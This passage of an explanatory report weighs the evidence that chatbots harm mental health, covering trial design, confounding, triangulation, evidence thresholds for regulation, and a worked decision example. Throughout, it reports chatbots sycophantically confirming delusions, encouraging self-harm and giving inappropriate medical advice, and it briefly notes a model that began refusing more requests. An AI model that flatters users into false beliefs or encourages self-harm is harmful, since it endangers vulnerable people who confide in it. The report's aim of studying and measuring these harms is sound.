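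| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

With 235,000 people in each group, researchers would expect about 24 cases in one and 47 in the other. In a trial the size of the one by Zhao and colleagues, they would expect none in either group. Yet if this risk doubled among 900 million users, roughly the number ChatGPT had in early 2026, 90,000 more people would be harmed.

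The trial would need 470,000 people in total, or about 0.05% of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI could quickly assign that many users to different versions. Outside researchers could not afford the trial, because participants alone would cost about $31 million at the rates that Zhao and colleagues paid.

An encouragement trial would have to be much larger. If encouragement raised use from 30% to 50%, as in the earlier example, the risk would be 1.3 in 10,000 without encouragement and 1.5 with it. Detecting that difference would take about 5.5 million people per group.

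Even OpenAI would need to survey users or link accounts to medical records to find out who became ill, because its records show conversations, not diagnoses. If one user in ten answered a survey, it would have to invite 4.7 million people, and those who had become most unwell might not reply. A company could instead compare how often each group's conversations show signs of delusion, which are more common and easier to count. But a new version might change how people write about their delusions without changing how many people have them.

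### Changing models, shifting baselines and contaminated controls

Researchers who run trials of AI face further problems that drug trials mostly avoid. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI improves people's performance at a task. Many of these studies test whether AI would help someone misuse biology or break into computers, but trials of harm to users face similar difficulties. The studies discussed had a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews may not reflect what companies know from their own experiments.

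Unlike a drug, a chatbot may change during a trial. One interviewee had planned a cybersecurity study around a model that could install and run software, but the model then started refusing more requests. If an update reaches every participant at once, the groups remain comparable, but the researchers are measuring the effect of a changing product. If it reaches some participants before others, people in the same group receive different treatments. Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study. The result would then apply to that version, which the public may have stopped using by the time the study is published.

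The control group's behaviour also changes. If researchers let controls use a search engine, it may now answer with AI. People also get better at using chatbots, so repeating the study six months later may give a different result even with the same model. One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which researchers keep updating the point of comparison and miss a large change made up of small ones.

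Control participants can also cheat by using AI. As another interviewee pointed out, patients who don't get the drug in a clinical trial probably can't obtain it elsewhere, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Suppose AI improves a score by 10 points, 90% of the treatment group use it, and 30% of the control group use it secretly. The difference between the groups would be only 6 points. Researchers can recover the 10-point effect by dividing 6 by the difference in use (60 percentage points, or 0.6), but only if they know how many people cheated.

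Close supervision can prevent cheating over a few hours. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), two supervisors in each computer room used seating charts to record any student who broke the rules, and students were surveyed afterwards about what they had used. Zhao and colleagues could not watch people for two weeks, so they used software to check participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages from any device. They had to rely on participants' word about whether they had used other chatbots on their phones. Paskov and colleagues describe another remedy, an amnesty after the study in which participants can admit to cheating without losing their payment.

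One interviewee called phased product launches a missed opportunity, because companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once. Working with academics to decide who gets it first would require little extra from companies. It would also let researchers study many ordinary users, whereas in most of the studies discussed they relied on whoever they could easily recruit.

### Consent and the ethics of randomising users

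Doctors usually justify a randomised trial by uncertainty about which treatment is better. By that standard, a trial of most chatbot updates is hard to object to. A company that releases an untested update to everyone also exposes people to an unknown risk, but it learns much less because it has no control group. Delaying the update for randomly chosen users provides a control group and exposes fewer people at first.

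The case for randomising is weaker when there is good reason to expect harm. Randomly withholding a safeguard that probably prevents suicides would be hard to defend unless the company could not yet supply it to everyone. Assigning people with a history of psychosis to a sycophantic chatbot would be worse, even though their risk may be the most important to measure. Researchers can sometimes reduce exposure instead, by asking existing users to stop using the chatbot or giving them a less sycophantic version.

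Participants in the academic trials knew they were taking part in research. Zhao and colleagues obtained informed consent and approval from a university ethics board, and Kirk and colleagues also monitored participants' welfare throughout. In an ordinary A/B test, users may notice only that the chatbot seems different. Asking each user for consent would make the groups less representative and might change how they behaved. A company could instead tell all its users that it runs such experiments, let them opt out, and have an independent board review any test that might affect their mental health.

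Protecting participants also limits what researchers can learn from a trial. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain in the 2025 preprint of their *Science* study that they chose fairly minor conflicts to limit distress, and they warn in the final paper that the effects in real life could be far more severe. During the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, some of which gave medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under human supervision, which most people who confide in chatbots don't have.

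Ending a trial can hurt people too. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Some 44% said goodbye to it when offered the chance.

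## Combining conflicting evidence and deciding when to act

A trial can measure a chatbot's average effect without confounding, but it usually misses rare harms. Case reports can document those harms but seldom establish what caused them. Regulators, doctors and companies therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence, often before the best studies are finished. Epidemiologists had the same difficulty with smoking and industrial dust, because they could not randomly assign people to 40 years of exposure.

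### Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints

In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine viewpoints to consider when deciding whether a link between an exposure and an illness justifies concluding that one causes the other.

| Viewpoint | Question |
|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the harm among exposed people? |
| Consistency | Have different researchers found the link in different places and circumstances? |
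| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one kind of harm, or with ill health in general? |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come before the harm? |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable way for the exposure to cause the harm? |
| Coherence | Does a causal explanation fit what else is known about the illness? |
| Experiment | Does the harm become rarer when someone removes the exposure? |
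| Analogy | Do similar exposures cause similar harms? |

Bradford Hill meant his nine viewpoints to help people decide whether any other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect. He did not mean them as a checklist, and he thought that no single one was conclusive or indispensable.

A strong association leaves fewer alternative explanations. Smokers died of lung cancer nine to ten times as often as non-smokers, and a hidden trait that produced such a gap would have to be so closely tied to smoking that researchers should have noticed it. Smokers died of coronary thrombosis at most twice as often, and a lack of exercise or a poor diet could more easily account for that. The E-value is a formula for how strongly a hidden trait would have to be linked to both the exposure and the outcome to explain the association.

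Repeating a study can repeat its mistake, so consistent results can still be wrong. In one of Bradford Hill's examples, researchers compare how often ulcer surgery patients and hernia surgery patients report a recent family crisis. A man whose wife has just left him can put off a hernia operation, but not treatment for a perforated ulcer. Crises will therefore seem to cause ulcers however often researchers repeat the study. Bradford Hill gave more weight to similar results reached in quite different ways.

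### Triangulation

*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) developed this idea into a method called triangulation, which compares results from at least two approaches whose main sources of error are different and unrelated. The approaches must address the same causal question, and researchers should state which way each is likely to err. Agreement is most convincing when the likely errors run in opposite directions. If one study probably exaggerates a harm, another probably understates it, and both find the harm, neither error can explain the agreement.

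Lawlor and colleagues illustrate this with blood pressure and heart disease. Drug trials, long-term studies of populations and comparisons of people with different genes all found that lower blood pressure reduced heart disease. The effect was smallest in the trials and largest in the genetic comparisons. The known errors could not explain this order, because they should have exaggerated the effect in the trials and population studies. The length of exposure could explain it, since the trials covered an average of 4.6 years of lower blood pressure, the population studies about 13, and the genetic comparisons about 55. For the same reason, a four-week chatbot trial that finds no harm and a study that finds harm after two years of use could both be right.

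Running several statistical adjustments on the same survey is not triangulation. Lawlor and colleagues point out that the results would all share any confounding the survey did not measure, so they could agree and still be wrong. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary methods in advance rather than relying on existing studies. So far, most chatbot studies have not been planned to complement one another in this way.

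### Whether chatbots worsen mental illness or self-harm

It helps to separate what chatbots do from what happens to their users. There is strong evidence that chatbots sometimes encourage delusions or self-harm, including chat logs from individual cases, Anthropic's counts of conversations in which Claude confirmed delusions, and tests with simulated users. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, describes the largest recent test, in which researchers ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The simulated users had depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment, and the chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns in their thinking.

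These sources have different weaknesses. The published cases are ones that went badly, the simulated users may not write like real patients, and Anthropic relied on a language model to rate the conversations. None of these weaknesses could have produced all three results.

It is harder to show that users become ill as a result. For depression, the link is weak. The largest association that Perlis and colleagues reported in their one-time survey was among people aged 45 to 64, in whom daily AI use was associated with 50% greater odds of at least moderate depression, according to HMP Global Learning Network. That is far below the ninefold difference for smoking and lung cancer. Depression did not clearly rise with use either, since people who used AI several times a day scored slightly lower for depression than people who used it once a day. When the same team followed people over time in an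 emulated trial, the association disappeared, and they concluded that confounding may explain the earlier findings.

The second study deals better with the possibility that depression leads people to use AI, although many participants dropped out, which could have hidden some harm. Together, the two studies make a large average effect on depression unlikely. Neither measured psychosis, so they provide almost no evidence about it.

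Studies also disagree about whether mental health problems or chatbot use comes first. A study of 3,843 adolescents, included in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. Folk and Dunn found some sign that isolation and chatbot use influenced each other in adults. Even if illness usually comes first, the chatbot could make it worse. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a loop in which a vulnerable person talks to a chatbot for long periods, the chatbot endorses their unusual beliefs, and the person withdraws further from people who might have challenged those beliefs.

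The pattern of symptoms offers some support for this. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that reports of psychosis linked to chatbots describe delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thinking. A chatbot that agrees with everything could strengthen a false belief, but it is less obvious how it would make someone hear voices. However, chat logs also record delusions better than other symptoms, and relatives and journalists may be more likely to connect a chatbot with a strange belief than with hearing voices.

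Some figures appear to conflict because they measure different things. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. OpenAI found explicit signs of suicidal planning in 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a week. The survey asked adolescents what chatbots had ever said to them, while OpenAI counted what users of all ages wrote that week. Both figures could be accurate, but neither measures how often chatbots cause self-harm.

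How cases come to light also affects which harm seems most common. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found that news reports mentioned suicidal thoughts and behaviour most often. In the Danish psychiatric records, delusions were most common. Journalists have more reason to cover a suicide, and families can bring a lawsuit over one. The Danish ranking is therefore a better guide to which harm is more frequent, though it is based on only 17 patients.

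No trial has taken chatbots away from people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts to see whether they improve. The trials of ordinary users found small average effects or none, which does not rule out severe harm to a few people.

National statistics might not reveal such a harm either. If 2% of adults used chatbots heavily and this doubled their risk of psychosis, the number of new cases would rise by only 2%, which could easily pass for ordinary variation.

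The combined evidence makes it likely that chatbots have worsened delusions or suicidal crises in some people, usually alongside other causes such as drugs or lost sleep. It does not show how many people have been affected. Experts on a panel described in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reached a similar view.

### What the research has not measured

Alexander Diel and colleagues published the broadest review of this research in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026. They found 119 papers on how chatbots might harm mental health and identified 22 types of harm, including false information, flattery, emotional dependence, breaches of privacy and the sudden shutdown of a chatbot that someone relies on.

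The 22 possible harms on the list all come from 32 papers that discuss harms without collecting data. Thirteen of those papers mention privacy and nine mention flattery, but this shows only what concerned their writers. Diel and colleagues say it is still unclear how often any of these harms occurs or how badly it affects users. The other 87 papers vary widely in what they can show.

| Subject | Papers | Main kind of evidence | What remains unknown |
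|---|---|---|---|
| Using chatbots for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests of chatbots' answers, mostly to invented patients | Whether bad answers harm the people who read them |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Surveys, interviews and 3 experiments | Long-term effects, and whether chatbots differ from older tools such as calculators |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 studies of associations at one time | Whether chatbots cause it, and how to measure it |
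| Psychosis | 7 | 6 theoretical papers and 1 test with simulated users | How often it happens, and whether chatbots cause it |

The evidence is weakest for psychosis, the most serious harm, because it would be unethical to randomly expose people to a chatbot that might cause it. The strongest evidence is for harm to thinking and learning, which researchers can study by running an essay-writing experiment in an afternoon.

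Dependence is especially hard to measure. One study in the review gave a questionnaire to 1,000 chatbot users and classified 76% of them as mildly to moderately dependent. A test that classifies so many users as dependent may be detecting ordinary enthusiasm. Many such questionnaires adapt questions about smartphone or internet addiction, and Diel and colleagues found none that anyone had checked against clinical symptoms of dependence on a chatbot as a companion.

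Diel and colleagues stopped searching in November 2025, so their review does not cover the emulated trial or other studies from 2026. They also left out research on benefits and did not grade the quality of the papers. They warn against reading the review as evidence that chatbots do more harm than good.

### The dispute over thresholds

Bradford Hill thought scientists should judge whether something causes harm without regard to the consequences, but that people deciding what to do should demand more evidence for some measures than for others. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because the restriction would do little harm if the suspicion was wrong. Fair evidence might justify replacing a possibly carcinogenic oil in a factory. Only very strong evidence would justify making people give up cigarettes or a fuel they liked burning at home.

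Researchers who study digital technology disagree about how to apply this to AI. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) argue that evidence arrives too slowly to protect anyone. They begin with the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A London inquest attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether such content was harmful. According to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, technology companies took years to give the coroner data about her final months.

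The University of Cambridge, where Orben works, describes a cycle that she and Matias want to break. Companies spend too little on safety research, which leaves the work to independent scientists who lack money and data. Because those scientists can't produce strong evidence in time, governments struggle to regulate, which gives companies even less reason to pay for research.

Orben and Matias propose public registries where people could report harms, and a standard they call "minimum viable evidence". Panels of experts, members of the public or affected communities would decide how much evidence of a possible harm is enough to start testing remedies. If a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret, the panel would require less evidence. Researchers would test remedies while still investigating the harm, instead of waiting for proof of its cause.

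*From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) warns that research on AI could repeat the mistakes of research on social media. It examines 25 prominent reviews of young people's use of technology and finds that most of the underlying studies measured associations at a single point in time. Many relied on people's own estimates of their "screen time", which lumps together homework, bullying and chatting with friends. In two of the reviews, the effects were smaller or more uniform in the higher-quality studies.

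Governments restricted children's gaming and social media use anyway. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred children under 16 from online gaming platforms between midnight and 6 a.m., but research suggested that the law had no effect. China limited under-18s to three hours of video games a week, and an early study found no fall in heavy play. Australia passed a ban on social media accounts for under-16s in 2024, possibly after misreading a study in which unhappiness and social media use each predicted the other. Mansfield and colleagues object that such limits shift responsibility from companies to parents and leave harmful content in place. Two of them disclose that they contribute to a research project involving Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, but say that Meta had no power to approve their contributions.

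Orben and Matias have a good answer to the charge that they would act on weak evidence. Their lower standard applies to testing a remedy, and a randomised test of a safer design would produce the causal evidence that Mansfield and colleagues want. A registry could also rank possible harms for investigation without declaring anything harmful. Consumer Reports, which has worked with Matias on the idea, describes a "Bad if true" list that would do this while scientists kept high standards for conclusions. Waiting for better evidence also rewards a company that holds the data for not sharing it.

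Mansfield and colleagues can reply that a measure aimed at the wrong cause doesn't save time. South Korea kept its gaming curfew for ten years, and in that time lawmakers could believe they had dealt with the problem. Reports from the public may also draw attention to whatever the news has covered most. Mansfield and colleagues do want governments to act. They want companies to share data, users to be able to donate their own records, and researchers to continuously update reviews of the evidence.

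The two sides therefore disagree less about tests than about laws. Both could support a randomised trial of a less flattering chatbot on fairly weak evidence, but Mansfield and colleagues would demand much more evidence before a ban. The harder disagreement is over how to treat a company that refuses to cooperate. Its secrecy is poor evidence that its product is dangerous, since companies keep secrets for many reasons. But lowering the standard of evidence for acting against it can make sense as an incentive, because the company can restore the higher standard by opening its records.

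The dispute is also partly about which question to ask. Mansfield and colleagues cite a US National Academies report, which found that published research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health "at the population level". *Social Media Is Harming Young People* instead addresses whether a product is reasonably safe for children. A toy that chokes one child in 100,000 can fail that test without changing national death rates. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that reviewers tend to trust randomised trials over other studies, even though trials of social media have their own flaws. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* distinguishes quitting alone from everyone quitting together, a difference that also affects trials of chatbots.

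Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state's legislature, had to choose between these positions. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), its staff found little evidence that particular chatbot features cause emotional harm across the population. They still recommended legislation, because some users had suffered extreme harm and companies' voluntary commitments had not worked for social media. Mansfield and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from social media, where they think laws got ahead of the evidence. But JCOTS also recommended making companies disclose more information and reviewing the law's effects, which would help answer that objection.

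### A worked example

The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm each possible error would do, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a regulator suspects that a chatbot's memory of past conversations deepens users' delusions. If the suspicion is right, switching the memory off would prevent 20 psychiatric admissions a month, even after allowing for what users lose. If it is wrong, users would lose a helpful feature for nothing, which the regulator judges to be as bad as five admissions a month. A study of existing records will settle the question in 12 months.

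| Cost over 12 months, in admissions | Suspicion is right | Suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the memory off now | 0 | 60 |
| Wait for the study | 240 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the suspicion is right, D the cost of delay (240) and F the cost of a false alarm (60). The expected cost of acting now is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of waiting is pD. Acting is better when

p > F/(F + D)

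Here the threshold is 60/300, or 20%. The regulator should switch the memory off even if the suspicion is probably wrong, because a mistake would do little harm and the company can restore the feature after a year. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Situation | Cost of delay | Cost of false alarm | Act if probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company can restore the memory after the study | 240 | 60 | 20% |
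| A law keeps the memory off for five years, whatever the study finds | 240 | 300 | 56% |
| The same law, but the study takes three months | 60 | 300 | 83% |
| Company can restore the memory, which causes 2 admissions a month instead of 20 | 24 | 60 | 71% |

A measure that is hard to reverse needs stronger evidence, especially if a good study will finish soon. But the loss from waiting is small only if someone is doing the study. If nobody were doing one, and the regulator expected to be just as uncertain in five years, that loss would rise to 1,200 and the threshold for the five-year law would drop back to 20%.

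In the last row of the table, reducing the number of admissions from 20 a month to two raises the threshold from 20% to 71%, although the probability that the memory is harmful has not changed. The regulator needs the missing rates to know which row applies, and better evidence that chatbots can cause psychosis would not supply them.

The harm from a false alarm is just as uncertain. Stokel-Walker (2025), in *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise*, asks what would happen if chatbots were no longer available, and notes that demand for mental health services in Britain has risen by 21% since 2016. Some people who lost a chatbot would have no therapist to turn to. Reversing a measure, for example by restoring a withdrawn chatbot, may not undo its effects. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Users compared the loss to a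 death, and some tried to recreate their companion with another chatbot.

Some measures burden patients so little that almost any evidence of harm justifies them. Shah and Morrin suggest that psychiatrists ask patients which chatbots they use and how often, and consider an agreed plan to limit a patient's access during an acute psychotic episode. If the chatbot turns out to be harmless, the plan will only have limited the patient's conversations with it for a few weeks.

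### How a successful fix removes the evidence for it

In the example, researchers could answer the question from existing records. If they instead need to observe people who are still using the memory feature, switching it off for everyone ends the study, and the regulator may never learn whether the measure was necessary.

Suppose doctors report 40 admissions a month linked to a chatbot, the company changes the model, and reports fall to ten. The company can say that the change prevented 30 admissions a month, while a sceptic can say that journalists lost interest, doctors stopped asking, or 40 was an unusually bad month. The totals fit either explanation. A few years later, someone who sees only ten reports a month might conclude that the danger was exaggerated and the safeguard is no longer worth keeping.

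A nickel refinery in South Wales, another of Bradford Hill's examples, shows how people can recognise a hazard after it has gone. The refinery changed its processes in 1923, before anyone had noticed a danger. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of its roughly 1,000 workers and pensioners died of lung cancer, when about one would have been normal, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, which is very rare. Nobody who started work after 1923 developed nasal cancer. By 1965 researchers had still not identified the substance responsible, but the contrast between earlier and later workers convinced Bradford Hill that the hazard had been real.

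That contrast was visible because cancer takes decades to develop and the refinery's records showed when each man had started. A chatbot company may replace a model within months and delete old conversations, and most users don't know which version they were using when they became ill. To keep a comparison possible, the company would have to keep the old model and a protected sample of its conversations, and record which version each user had.

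A holdback group would give a clearer answer. Suppose the company had left a random 10% of users on the old model for three months. If the change caused the fall from 40 admissions a month to 10, about 12 people in the holdback group would be admitted. If reports would have fallen anyway, about 3 would be. Both groups would see the same news and visit the same doctors, so changes in attention could not explain a difference between them.

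But if the change works, getting the answer this way means nine extra admissions. The comparison therefore has to begin early, while the evidence is still weak enough for a trial to be ethical. Virginia's planned review of its law would face the same problem if legislators designed the review only after the law took effect. They could require companies to start measuring, before the law takes effect, how often their chatbots encourage delusions or self-harm, and to keep using the same measure afterwards.
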